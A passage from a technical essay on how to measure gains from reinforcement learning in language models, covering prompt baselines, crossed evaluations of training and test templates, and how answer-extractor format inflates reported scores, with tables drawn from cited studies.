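For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the search selected a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". Average entropy fell from 1.46 bits to 0.44. Agreement is only a proxy for accuracy, and one opening, "Problem", had the fifth-lowest entropy of the 20 but scored just 6.3% on MATH-500. Still, the search worked well here, because when the researchers tested 500 openings directly on MATH-500, the best scored only 1.1 points higher than the selected one.

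The next table compares the base model with a version that the institute trained directly from it by reinforcement learning. All three columns use the prompt from that training, and each score is the average over 32 replies per problem, in percent.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with fixed opening | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 |
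| HumanEval (code) | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 |

On MATH-500, a two-token opening improved the untrained model's score as much as the whole training run did. The trained model kept a lead on the harder competition sets, and on AIME 2024 the opening recovered only about half of the gain from training. An untrained model can still score higher on a hard set, though. With the opening "Alright,", Qwen3-14B rose from 10.1% to 30.0% on AIME 2024, while its trained counterpart scored 26.6%.

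Longer replies can't account for most of the improvement from "Okay", although Olmo's replies did grow from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700. Wang and colleagues found that some other openings produced replies twice as long as the "Okay" replies but scored below the base model with no fixed opening. Ten openings with randomly drawn tokens also lengthened the replies, but scored between 27% and 47%. When the researchers cut off all replies at the same length and scored them again, the "Okay" replies were ahead at every cap from 1,000 tokens up, and reached the trained model's accuracy with about half its token cap.

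The training data is the better explanation. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in a late stage of Olmo's pretraining. When the researchers replaced every "okay" with "chicken" and repeated a short version of that stage, replies opening with "Chicken" reached 37.2% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% with the unedited data.

The probability of a reply splits into two factors:

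p(opening, rest | question) = p(opening | question) × p(rest | question, opening).

Reinforcement learning can change either factor. In these runs it mostly changed the first, raising the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65. After the first two positions, the trained and untrained models mostly predicted similar next tokens when given the same preceding text. If the "Okay" opening is equally likely on every problem, its increased probability would by itself raise accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to about 63%. Other good openings probably account for much of the remaining gain, because the untrained Olmo matched the trained model's accuracy when it continued openings that the trained model had written.

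This is strong evidence that training on verifiable answers mostly makes these models more likely to use a way of reasoning they already had. It doesn't show that training in general adds nothing, because the study covers only reinforcement learning applied directly to base models, several of which had seen reasoning examples in pretraining. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and they note that longer pipelines with several training stages may add abilities that no opening can bring out.

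The study also helps answer the LessWrong reader's question of whether a better interface raises both models' scores. With the prompt used to train Olmo, the opening added 35.7 points to the base model's score and 0.3 to the trained model's. With a different prompt, which asked for a boxed answer, it added 38.4 and 24.7 points. A trained model can therefore also benefit substantially from the opening when the prompt differs from the one used in training.

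### Gains that survive a better baseline

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, gave the untrained Qwen2.5-32B bare questions because that clearly worked best, and ran each trained model in its own template. The untrained model scored 16.8% on AIME 2024. Three models that other groups had trained from it by reinforcement learning scored 27.3%, 41.9% and 50.6%, and a version fine-tuned on 920 solutions from the stronger model DeepSeek R1 scored 61.2%. Gains this large are hard to attribute to a poor baseline template.

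In the same comparison, the trained model that scored 50.6% on AIME scored 68.0% on MATH-500, slightly below the untrained model's 70.1%. Hu and colleagues suggest that answer format lowered its score, because its training had accepted only whole-number answers, which suits AIME but not MATH-500.

Prompt optimization gives another kind of baseline. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) used GEPA, a method in which a language model reads graded attempts and rewrites the prompt. On CodeIO, a code-reasoning task, the better prompt raised the untrained model from 22.8% to 30.2%, while reinforcement learning reached 41.4%. On HoVer-hard, a fact-checking task, the better prompt raised the score from 2.6% to 10.1%, while reinforcement learning reached 19.7%. Training still beat the better prompt on both tasks, but the prompt alone achieved about two-fifths of the gain. The researchers also trained a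 model with the optimized prompt from the start. It reached 41.5% on CodeIO and 19.3% on HoVer-hard, about the same as ordinary training, so the better prompt no longer gave an advantage after training.

It is harder to tell whether the surviving gain is a new ability. Researchers often test this by giving each model many attempts at each problem and counting the problems it solves at least once. If training only made good replies more frequent, the untrained model should catch up as attempts increase. On AIME 2024, Hu and colleagues' weakest reinforcement-learning model led the base model by 10.5 points with one attempt and by 1.8 with eight. Their strongest was still 24.4 points ahead with eight. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved during pretraining and found improvements with both one attempt and 32. The paper interprets this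 as evidence that training had widened the range of problems the model could solve.

### Tuning the baseline's prompt

An evaluator should begin with a varied list of prompts for the untrained model, including the bare question, the developer's documented template, the template used in training, a few worked examples, and a plain instruction to put the answer where the extractor will look for it. A base model may also benefit from a fixed opening. The list should also include prompts that don't look sensible. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* (2025) reports that putting meaningless LaTeX placeholder text around the question raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt.

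The prompt search should use questions similar to the test questions but separate from them, because the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose that 20 prompts are equally good and the model solves 60% of problems with each. On 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500), or 2.2 points, and the highest of 20 independent scores would be about 4 points too high. On a 30-question exam, it would be about 17 points too high. The real excess is smaller because all the prompts are tested on the same questions, but choosing a prompt on AIME and then reporting the AIME score is still a bad idea. If the evaluator has no answer key for the search questions, they can use answer agreement instead of accuracy and check some replies by hand.

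More effort doesn't guarantee a better prompt. Wang and colleagues also used GEPA, with access to correct answers, to search for reply openings for Olmo-3-7B. The resulting opening, a sentence about analysing the problem carefully, reached 67.0% on MATH-500, 10.9 points below the two-token opening. An evaluator who used that result as the baseline would have credited training with a gain that disappears with a better search. Using at least two different search methods is therefore worthwhile.

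The trained model should get the same search, with the same number of candidates and the same questions. The GSM8K row in the Olmo table suggests that the training template may not suit it. The trained model scored only 60.5% there, but it solved 97.2% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts.

Decoding settings need similar care. Each model should run at the temperature its developer recommends. If a base model has no recommended temperature, the evaluator can choose one using the search questions. The length cap should be the same for both models and high enough that neither often hits it, because a low cap can put a model that writes longer solutions at a disadvantage. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a 7B model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to write long solutions averaged 28.5% with a cap of 3,000 tokens, well below the untrained model's 38.2% on bare questions. With a cap of 8,000,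 the fine-tuned model averaged 54.7%.

Finally, the report should give the score of each model in its best interface and the scores of both in every shared prompt. Wang and colleagues' figures for Olmo-3-32B on MATH-500 show why one number won't do:

| Prompt | Base model (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed answer | 46.0 | 54.3 | 8.3 |
| Boxed answer, with a fixed opening | 91.5 | 92.4 | 0.9 |
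| RL-Zero prompt | 69.8 | 89.7 | 19.9 |
| RL-Zero prompt, with a fixed opening | 85.2 | 89.8 | 4.6 |

Training adds 19.9 points for someone who uses the RL-Zero prompt unchanged, and 0.9 points for someone who can choose any prompt in the table. In the second case, both models score above 90%, which leaves the benchmark little room to show a difference. Chandak and colleagues also ask researchers to release the trained weights and every individual reply, so that a reader who doubts the baseline can rerun it.

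## Crossing training and test interfaces to split a gain

In a crossed evaluation, the evaluator tests both models with every shared prompt and arranges the scores in a grid, with models as rows and interfaces as columns. Comparing the cells helps to separate greater ability from familiarity with one interface.

### Four scores

The smallest grid has four cells. In this invented example, Q is the template used in training and P is one that suits the baseline. Scores are in percent.

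| | Under P | Under Q | Q minus P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62 | 48 | −14 |
| Tuned model | 64 | 70 | +6 |
| Gain from tuning | 2 | 22 | 20 |

The number in the bottom right corner is the interaction:

interaction = [S(tuned, Q) − S(baseline, Q)] − [S(tuned, P) − S(baseline, P)] = 22 − 2 = 20.

The last column gives the same result. Moving from P to Q lowers the baseline's score by 14 points and raises the tuned model's by 6, so training changed the score difference between the two interfaces by 20 points. If the interaction were zero, the evaluator would measure the same gain under P and Q.

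| Number | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 22, the gain under Q | How much better is the tuned model in a product that must use Q? |
| 2, the gain under P | How much improves if the weights change and the prompts stay as they were? |
| 8, best against best (70 − 62) | How much better is the tuned model when each model gets the interface that suits it? |
| 12, the average of 22 and 2 | How much do users gain if half of them use P and half use Q? |
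| 20, the interaction | How much does the gain depend on the interface? |

A team deciding whether to replace its old model usually needs the 8-point gain, because it can change the prompt together with the weights. If it reported the gain under Q instead, 14 of the 22 points would be interface gain. But some teams can't choose the prompt. If other software only accepts Q's output format, the old model would score 48 in the product, so 22 is the right number. If thousands of customers have already written prompts in the style of P, the right number is 2.

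The interaction alone isn't enough to make the decision. If the tuned model had scored 44 under P and 50 under Q, the interaction would still be 20, but the baseline's best score would be 12 points higher than the tuned model's.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, also base the choice of score on how the model will be used. They recommend the score with the best phrasing for a developer who will build one fixed prompt into an application, and the average over phrasings for one who releases a model for general use. On a rhyming task, two of their models shared first place with 74% under their best phrasings, but averaged only 17% and 15% across phrasings. Those models are now very old, but the same choice comes up with any model whose users write their own prompts.

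### A real grid with five templates

The Llama 2 experiments by Lyu and colleagues can be read as a crossed evaluation. The next table shows GSM8K scores for the untuned model and two of their five tuned models, with the gain over the untuned model in brackets.

| Test template | Untuned | Tuned with chat markers only | Tuned with Alpaca wording inside chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal plain text | 15.3 | 25.1 (+9.8) | 7.5 (−7.8) |
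| Alpaca plain text | 9.1 | 20.8 (+11.7) | 32.5 (+23.4) |
| Chat markers only | 20.3 | 33.4 (+13.1) | 15.6 (−4.8) |
| Alpaca wording inside chat markers | 20.6 | 24.7 (+4.1) | 33.1 (+12.5) |
| Chat markers with safety prompt | 6.5 | 30.0 (+23.5) | 21.8 (+15.2) |

The two training runs look equally good when each is tested with its best template, with gains of 12.8 and 12.5 points. Averaged over the five templates, the gains are 12.4 and 7.7, and the run with Alpaca wording made the model worse in two of them. This difference is irrelevant for a product with one fixed template, but it matters a lot to a company that publishes the weights, since it won't control the template.

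### Two answer formats, two requests

A more controlled version of the design crosses two training formats with two requests at test. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) tests whether rewarding one answer format makes a model worse at following a request for another. Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an existing assistant model, were trained with RLVR on 7,377 GSM8K questions. One learned to put the final answer after the marker `####`, the other to put it inside `\boxed{}`. During training, each copy was asked for its own format and earned a reward only if the correct answer appeared in that format. The data, their order and the other settings were the same for both.

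The researchers then asked the original model and both trained copies for each format on all 1,319 test questions. These are the scores from one pair of training runs, in percent, with an extractor that reads only the requested format:

| Model | Asked for `####` | Asked for a box |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.7 | 91.7 |
| Trained with `####` | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| Trained with boxes | 56.4 | 92.3 |

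An evaluator who used `####` throughout would report a gain of 13.9 points for the first trained copy, but its best score is only 0.6 points above the untrained model's best score. Before training, 150 replies (11.4% of the test) followed the marker with a dollar amount such as $12, which the extractor could not read because of the currency symbol. Learning to leave out the symbol could therefore account for most of the 13.9 points.

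The copy trained with boxes lost 21.3 points when asked for `####`. To find out why, Chang and colleagues counted how often a reply contained an answer in the requested format, whether or not the answer was correct. Before training, 95.5% of replies to the `####` request contained one. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with five seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run, and committed to the last two before seeing their results.

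| Seed | Replies with the requested `####` answer after boxed training (%) | Change from before training (points) | Interaction, requested format only (points) | Interaction, whole reply read (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 60.1 | −35.3 | +35.2 | −1.0 |
| 84 | 25.6 | −69.8 | +71.8 | +0.2 |
| 85 | 98.0 | +2.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 86 | 59.5 | −35.9 | +35.6 | −0.9 |
| 87 | 21.1 | −74.4 | +73.4 | +1.1 |

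The interaction here is the `####` copy's lead over the other trained copy when both are asked for `####`, minus its lead when both are asked for a box.

In the four seeds with large losses, nearly every reply without an answer in the requested format had a boxed answer instead (1,038 of 1,041 in seed 87). The interaction almost disappears in the last column, which uses Math-Verify, a program that looks for an answer anywhere in the reply. So the boxed copies generally still solved the problems but put the answers in the wrong place, which is harmless for a human reader but serious for software that looks for `####`.

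The harm went in only one direction. After `####` training, all five copies still boxed their answers on request at least 99.5% of the time. Qwen already boxed answers very reliably before training, so boxed training may have strengthened an existing habit, while `####` training added a weaker one.

The average loss was 42.6 points, but that isn't representative of any of the five runs. A team that trained once with seed 85 would have concluded that the problem doesn't exist. Chang and colleagues also tried two rewordings of the request on 300 of the questions. Under both, the same four seeds got worse and seed 85 improved, but the size of the loss could change a lot. For seed 84, it was 71 points with the original wording and 41 with one of the rewordings.

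### Splitting the gain on a strict score

The same study splits a gain by scoring each stored reply twice. A strict extractor accepts only a number after `####`. A lenient one takes that number if there is one, and otherwise takes the last number in the reply. For any model, let the gap be the lenient score minus the strict score. Then

strict gain = (gap before training − gap after training) + lenient gain.

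Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with `####`, rose from 11.1% to 75.4% on the strict score. This looks like a model that could barely do school maths and then learned it. On the lenient score, the same replies rose from 70.7% to 75.4%. The gap was 59.7 points before training and zero after it, so

64.3 = 59.7 + 4.6.

| Model and prompt | Strict score before (%) | Strict score after (%) | Strict gain | Reduction in gap | Lenient gain |
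|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, default | 11.1 | 75.4 | 64.3 | 59.7 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rephrased | 54.4 | 74.5 | 20.1 | 16.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one worked example | 55.5 | 72.3 | 16.8 | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, default | 10.2 | 41.5 | 31.3 | 26.2 | 5.2 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, rephrased | 36.9 | 40.3 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, default | 77.7 | 91.6 | 13.9 | 14.1 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, default | 65.6 | 85.4 | 19.9 | 15.8 | 4.1 |

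(Some rows are off by a tenth because of rounding.)

Rephrasing the request raised the smaller Qwen's starting score from 11.1% to 54.4% without any training. Its starting score under lenient grading was 70.7% with both wordings, so the new wording seems to have changed where the model put its answers but not its arithmetic.

Choosing a better prompt for the baseline removed only part of the interface gain in this case. Across the three prompts, the trained Qwen's best strict score was still 19.9 points above the untrained model's best, about four times the lenient gain. The comparison needs both the baseline's best prompt and an extractor that can read both models' outputs. Lyu's re-scoring of released models, which measures the format share of a gain, uses such an extractor on a larger scale.

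The lenient gain of 4.6 points is small, but its 95% interval runs from 2.2 to 7.1, so it is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of questions. It also seems to grow with training. In a longer run, measured separately, the lenient gain was 1.7 points after 100 steps and 5.2 after 300.

The same problem affects counts of questions solved at least once in many attempts. Chang and colleagues sampled 256 replies per question from the smaller Qwen before and after training. Under strict scoring, the model gained 49 solved questions and lost 5, which looks like strong evidence that training widened the range of questions it can solve. Under lenient scoring of the same replies, it gained 5 and lost 10, a difference that chance could easily produce.

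### The human check

A lenient extractor can be wrong too, for instance when the last number in a reply comes from the question. Chang and colleagues therefore had two annotators, neither of them an author, separately read 625 replies from eight model states. The annotators first recorded the answer each reply gave, without seeing the correct answer or knowing which model wrote the reply. They marked the answers right or wrong only after locking those judgments. A third person settled disagreements, and the results include a range to account for cases that remained unclear.

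| Setting | Strict gain (points) | Gain by human judgment (points) | 95% interval for the human gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 64.3 | 2.1 to 4.8 | −27.2 to 30.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, GSM8K | 31.3 | 2.4 to 9.8 | −20.1 to 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500, average of three seeds | 8.5 | −9.7 to −6.6 | −33.4 to 6.3 |

In all three settings, the strict gain exceeds the human one by more than sampling error can explain. For the smaller Qwen, the lower end of the interval puts the excess at 33.9 points. Every interval in the last column includes zero, so the check can't establish whether any real gain remains. It is imprecise because people read only 166 of the 2,638 Qwen replies and the method for computing the intervals is deliberately conservative. The human check is therefore good evidence against the 64-point figure but only weak evidence for the 4.6-point one.

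In the last row, the 7B models trained with `####` on school maths attempted harder competition problems. Their strict score went up while the human estimate went down. In seed 83, whose replies can be checked individually, 67 of the 500 replies had a correct boxed value and a wrong value after `####`. One reply derived and boxed −50, then wrote 50 after the marker. Another turned 6 + 9i into 69.

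The model had apparently learned to put an unsigned whole number after `####`, which is the right form for nearly all school maths problems. Correct `####` answers rose from 178 to 246 on the 320 competition problems with such answers, but fell from 87 to 13 on the other 180. A person still needs to read some of the replies, because an extractor that reads only what follows the marker misses the correct −50, and one that searches the whole reply may accept it even though the reply ends with the wrong answer.

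### Changing only the marker

Reinforcement learning changes many things about a model's replies at once, so the crossed scores can't isolate what caused the model to favor one format. Chang and colleagues ran a cleaner test with supervised fine-tuning. They made two copies of 7,377 worked solutions, identical byte for byte except for the marker around the final answer, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on each. The training prompts contained the question and no format instruction.

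The preference is the model's score when asked for `####` minus its score when asked for a box, both read strictly. The original model's preference was −55.9 points, strongly in favour of boxes. It was +53.5 after training on the `####` copy and −55.4 after training on the boxed copy. Across three seeds, the difference between the two trained versions varied by only one point.

The version trained with `####` produced no correct boxed answer in any of the three seeds, even when asked for one. Its lenient score on those requests was 54% to 56%, so it was still solving problems but ignoring the format instruction. Training lowered the lenient score from about 70% to roughly 55% in both versions. A model can therefore learn a strong format habit while getting worse at the task, and an evaluator who tested only with `####` would report a large improvement.

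Two further experiments changed the reward. When the researchers rewarded correct answers wherever they appeared, the smaller Qwen's average strict gain dropped from 62.7 points to 7.3, although the three seeds ranged from −10.4 to +21.9. When they requested and rewarded boxed answers instead of `####`, the gain was 6.9 points, compared with 69.1 for `####`. Both runs finished at about 76% accuracy, but the boxed run started at 69% and the `####` run at 7%. Liu and colleagues found the same convergence with their three templates. SmolLM2, which used neither format reliably at first, gained about 30 points with either one. The size of these gains therefore depends mostly on how reliably the model used the format before training.

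### Small interactions and gains that survive

Interactions can also be small. Chang and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B to answer in JSON or XML, which the model already produced on request more than 97% of the time. Crossing the two trained copies gave interactions below 0.7 points in the requested format in all three seeds. On competition maths, where Qwen2.5-1.5B already boxed most of its answers, the strict and lenient gains were nearly identical, and neither exceeded 2.2 points.

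*Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) reports a milder effect in models that read images as well as text. Training a Qwen2.5 model with a single template raised its average penalty for altered test templates from about zero to 2.9 points, and training with several templates reduced that to 1.1. A penalty of this size could reverse a close comparison but is too small to produce a gain of 60 points.

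A crossed evaluation is most convincing when the tuned model's worst score beats the baseline's best. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes 12 models that were trained to draw random numbers from a stated distribution, using one prompt template, and then tested with four versions of the prompt. One version put the parameters in JSON, one added an irrelevant sentence about the weather, and one turned the request into a question. In all 12 models, the tuned version's largest error was smaller than the untuned version's smallest, which is hard to explain by familiarity with the training wording.

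Worked examples can strengthen the baseline further. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) gave untrained models four solved examples from the test tasks and scored the models in every template. Every model still scored lower on every measure than it did after training with the best multi-template method.

### Accounting and cause

The formula for the strict gain is true by definition. It would hold for any two extractors, including bad ones, so a split of 59.7 and 4.6 can't prove that format learning caused the first part and better reasoning the second. If training makes a model check its work and then state a clear final answer, that one change may raise both parts of the sum. The reward experiments are better evidence about cause because the researchers changed the requirement itself and the gain shrank.

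Crossed scores have a similar limit. In the invented example, going from the baseline under P to the tuned model under Q raises the score from 62 to 70. An evaluator can break these 8 points into two steps in either order:

| Order of the changes | Effect of new weights | Effect of new interface | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights first | +2 | +6 | 8 |
| Interface first | +22 | −14 | 8 |

Both lines are correct. Whenever there is an interaction, the share of a gain attributed to the weights depends on the order of the steps. Averaging the two orders gives +12 and −4, but these figures don't correspond to anything a team could do, so it is better to report the four scores.

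### Which interfaces, and how many runs

A grid covers only the interfaces someone chose to include. If a third template R gave the baseline 69 and did not raise the tuned model's best score, the best-against-best gain in the example would be 1 point instead of 8. Adding more test questions would not reveal this. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found the same problem with scores computed from models' internal activations. Different prompts ranked the models differently, and averaging over prompts could repair the comparison, but adding test items could not.

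Averaging makes sense only over prompts that measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires variants to share the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) adds that a paraphrase that introduces an extra criterion is a different measurement instrument. By these rules, an evaluator may average over three wordings of the `####` request, but should report `####` and boxed results separately.

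*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the ranking of prompts can change substantially when the test subset is small. This is one more reason to pick each model's interface on separate questions before filling in the grid.

The interaction is also noisier than the gains. With 500 different questions in each cell of the invented example, the standard error is about 2.2 points for the average gain, 3.0 for the gain under Q and 4.3 for the interaction. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, gets its figure by assuming that the interaction is half as large as the average effect and has twice the standard error. Relative to its size, the interaction's standard error is then four times as large, so matching the average effect's relative precision takes 4² times the data. An interaction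 of 20 points is easy to detect with 500 questions per cell, but one of 3 points is not. Using the same questions in every cell usually helps, because differences in difficulty largely cancel.

Adding test questions cannot make up for too few training runs. When Chang and colleagues scored seed 83 with the training reward's own rules, the interaction was 35.3 points, with a 95% interval of 32.4 to 38.1 for variation in the choice of questions. Two seeds later, on the ordinary strict score, it was −2.5. The strict interaction averages 42.7 points across the five seeds, with a standard error of about 14 if the seeds are treated as a random sample. An outside evaluator with one released checkpoint can fill in the four cells for that checkpoint, but finding out whether the recipe usually behaves that way requires repeating the training.

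## Checking how answers are read from the output

An answer extractor is usually a short list of patterns that a program tries in order. For GSM8K, the extractor in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) looks for a number after `####`, then for a boxed number, then for a number after "the answer is", and otherwise takes the last number in the reply. It found an answer in nearly every reply, which is expected because the last rule accepts any number, whether or not it was the model's answer.

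The program then has to match what it found to the key, and "2.00" and "2$" should count as equal. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured errors in both finding and matching answers. They asked 36 models to end each reply with "Final answer:" and compared pattern-based scores with those from a large language model that agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On open-ended maths, pattern-based scoring lowered Llama-3 70B's score by 30.4 points, 29.0 of them because the program found no answer. On multiple choice, it lowered Qwen-3 32B's score by 23.8 points, only 0.5 of them for that reason. The program had found Qwen's answers but failed to match them to the key, an error that an evaluator would miss by checking only how often the program found an answer. Qwen fell about 18 places in the ranking.

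Multiple-choice tests can avoid extraction by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the options, but evaluators must still choose a format. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Average accuracy was 77.8% when the prompt listed the options and the program compared the probabilities of their letters, and 41.5% when the prompt had no list and the program compared the probabilities of each option's full text.

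### The same answer in a different place

RLVR rewards an answer only if its extractor can find it, so training can teach the model to put answers where that extractor will find them. If the benchmark's extractor reads from the same place, the score can rise even when the answers stay the same.

*Same Answer, New Box* by Lyu measures how much of a gain comes from the way answers are extracted. One ARC-Challenge question asks for the average speed of a girl who runs 100 metres. The base model Qwen2.5-7B ends its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version trained by reinforcement learning on maths ends with "Anna's average speed is `\boxed{B}`." Both answers are correct, but an extractor that reads only boxed answers counts only the second.

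Lyu scored the same stored outputs twice, once with an extractor h copied from public code and once with a fixed extractor f written for the study. With A for accuracy,

reported gain = A(trained, h) − A(base, h)

fixed-extractor gain = A(trained, f) − A(base, f)

format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain

format share = format gain ÷ reported gain.

The format gain is the part of the interface gain that comes from the extractor. The fixed extractor accepts an option letter in a box, alone on a line, or after "the answer is", "Answer:", "option" or "choice". If it finds no letter in any of these forms, the answer counts as wrong for either model.

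On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the drop from 30.6 points with a box-only extractor to 9.8 with the fixed one gives a format gain of 20.8 points and a format share of 68%. Other public extractors gave quite different gains on the same outputs:

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | 30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | A box, or an answer stated in the text | 9.8 |
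| Qwen2.5-Math | The box first, then letters in the text | 1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line with "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Even 9.8 probably overstates the gain. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's replies and 7 of the trained model's. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the correct letter in 43 of those 56, mostly where the model had written out a whole option on its own line. Both models scored 90.0% when language models read the replies to 80 of the questions, so the answers in this example may not have improved at all.

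### The 82% and the check on it

Lyu tested seven pairs of base and trained models on three multiple-choice benchmarks outside the maths that the training rewards had checked: MMLU, its harder version MMLU-Pro, and ARC-Challenge. Each model answered up to 500 questions per benchmark under two prompts, one of which asked for a boxed letter. Each comparison covers one pair on one benchmark under one prompt, scored by one public extractor. Lyu pooled the comparisons that met three conditions: the reported gain was clearly positive, the fixed extractor could read at least half of each model's replies, and the rates at which it could read the two models' replies were no more than 20 points apart. Four pairs had such comparisons, and all four trained models come from one research group's SimpleRL releases.

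| Base model | Trained model | Comparisons | Format share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 15 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zero | 15 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 14 | 87 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | SimpleRL-Zoo | 2 | 109 |

(A share above 100% means that the fixed extractor found a loss.)

Over the 46 comparisons, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed one. The pooled format share, or total format gain divided by total reported gain, was 82%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 87%.

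The box-only extractors showed a format gain on multiple-choice questions because the trained models boxed their answers more often than the base models did. Among the multiple-choice replies that the fixed extractor could read, 58.3% of the trained models' replies contained a box, compared with 26.6% of the base models'. On the maths benchmarks MATH-500 and GSM8K, both kinds of model boxed at least 96% of their readable answers, and the box-only extractors showed almost no format gain.

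Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so the result needed an independent check. Two language models each extracted answers from 2,720 replies, and a third resolved their disagreements. The models were given the question, the options and one reply at a time, but not the answer key, the name of the model that wrote the reply, or any extractor's output. Their readings matched the fixed extractor's on 98.6% of the replies in which it had found a letter. In about a tenth of all replies, they found an answer that it had missed, and those answers were correct more often for the trained models. Based on their readings, 77% of the reported gain was format gain. The sample is too small to distinguish 77% from 82%, and no person has read the replies.

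### What changes the format share

The SimpleRL-Zoo paper reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 18.6 points on MMLU. On Lyu's outputs for the same two models, with the prompt that asked for a box, the change was 31.8 points with a box-only extractor, 3.8 with the fixed extractor, and −12.2 with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which the paper's own evaluation script is derived from. Lyu used different questions, prompts and decoding settings, so neither these figures nor the 82% can be used to correct the published result. The choice of extractor could still affect published results, however. Lyu looked at 18 recent releases and found 17 sets of multiple-choice results outside the training domain, at least 13 of which came from answers extracted from generated text.

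The format share depends heavily on the extractor. It was 85% and 83% for the two extractors that read only boxed answers, and 56% for the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also reads letters in the text. The share also depends on the prompt. Asking for a box lowered it from 86% to 79%, because base models then put more of their answers where the extractors could read them. In a pilot with another prompt, one pair's share on MMLU was 31%. That pair's base model stated no readable answer in 45% of its replies, so much of the training gain came from stating an answer at all, which the format share doesn't include.

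Lyu's choice of comparisons probably raises the share a little. Lyu included only comparisons with a clear reported gain, and these tend to have larger format gains because a large format gain makes a large reported gain more likely. Including every readable comparison with a non-zero reported gain lowers the share to 75%.

The most serious limit on Lyu's main result comes from a test on a larger model. Lyu compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO, another lab's reinforcement-learning recipe, and declared beforehand that if the share of the gain due to format was below 40%, the main result would apply only to models of 7B and below. The share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%, so nearly all of the reported gain remained after accounting for format. The 32B base model boxed 99.2% of its answers when asked, and the DAPO model boxed only 14.8% when not asked, so training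 had made little difference to where the extractors found the answers. This pair differs from the others in size, recipe and lab, and we can't tell from one pair which of these matters. It therefore makes sense to check where a particular baseline puts its answers before assuming that its successor's gain is mostly due to format.

A fixed extractor can also understate a trained model's accuracy. In a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, training moved answers away from the places Lyu's extractor reads, and the measured score fell 19 points on 100 questions. On the replies the extractor could read, the trained model scored 75.5% and the base model 73.8%.

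### Strict and lenient scores during training

Lyu compared finished models, while Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through its training. They recorded strict accuracy, which requires answer tags or a box around the answer, lenient accuracy, and the share of replies with such a wrapper. After training on GSM8K, strict accuracy rose by 13 percentage points on MATH-500 and 23 on GSM8K itself, while lenient accuracy rose by 3 and 5. In one example, before training, the model works out the correct answer, 7, and stops. After training, it does essentially the same arithmetic and adds the tags.

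Du and colleagues also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, few of them active at once, that people can often interpret. Training most strengthened the features that respond to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas. The researchers then added those features to the untrained model's activity as it wrote, without changing its weights. Strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%, and the share of replies with a wrapper rose from 9.2% to 60.0%. Lenient accuracy rose from 27.5% to 33.3%, well within the test's margin of error. This is better evidence about cause than a comparison of scores, because the researchers produced the format effect directly.

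After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy was 40.8%, against 30.0% for the comparison model, and strict accuracy was 40.8%, against 5.0%. Longer training therefore improved accuracy by about 11 points under lenient scoring, compared with about 36 under strict scoring.

### When repaired formatting looks like self-correction

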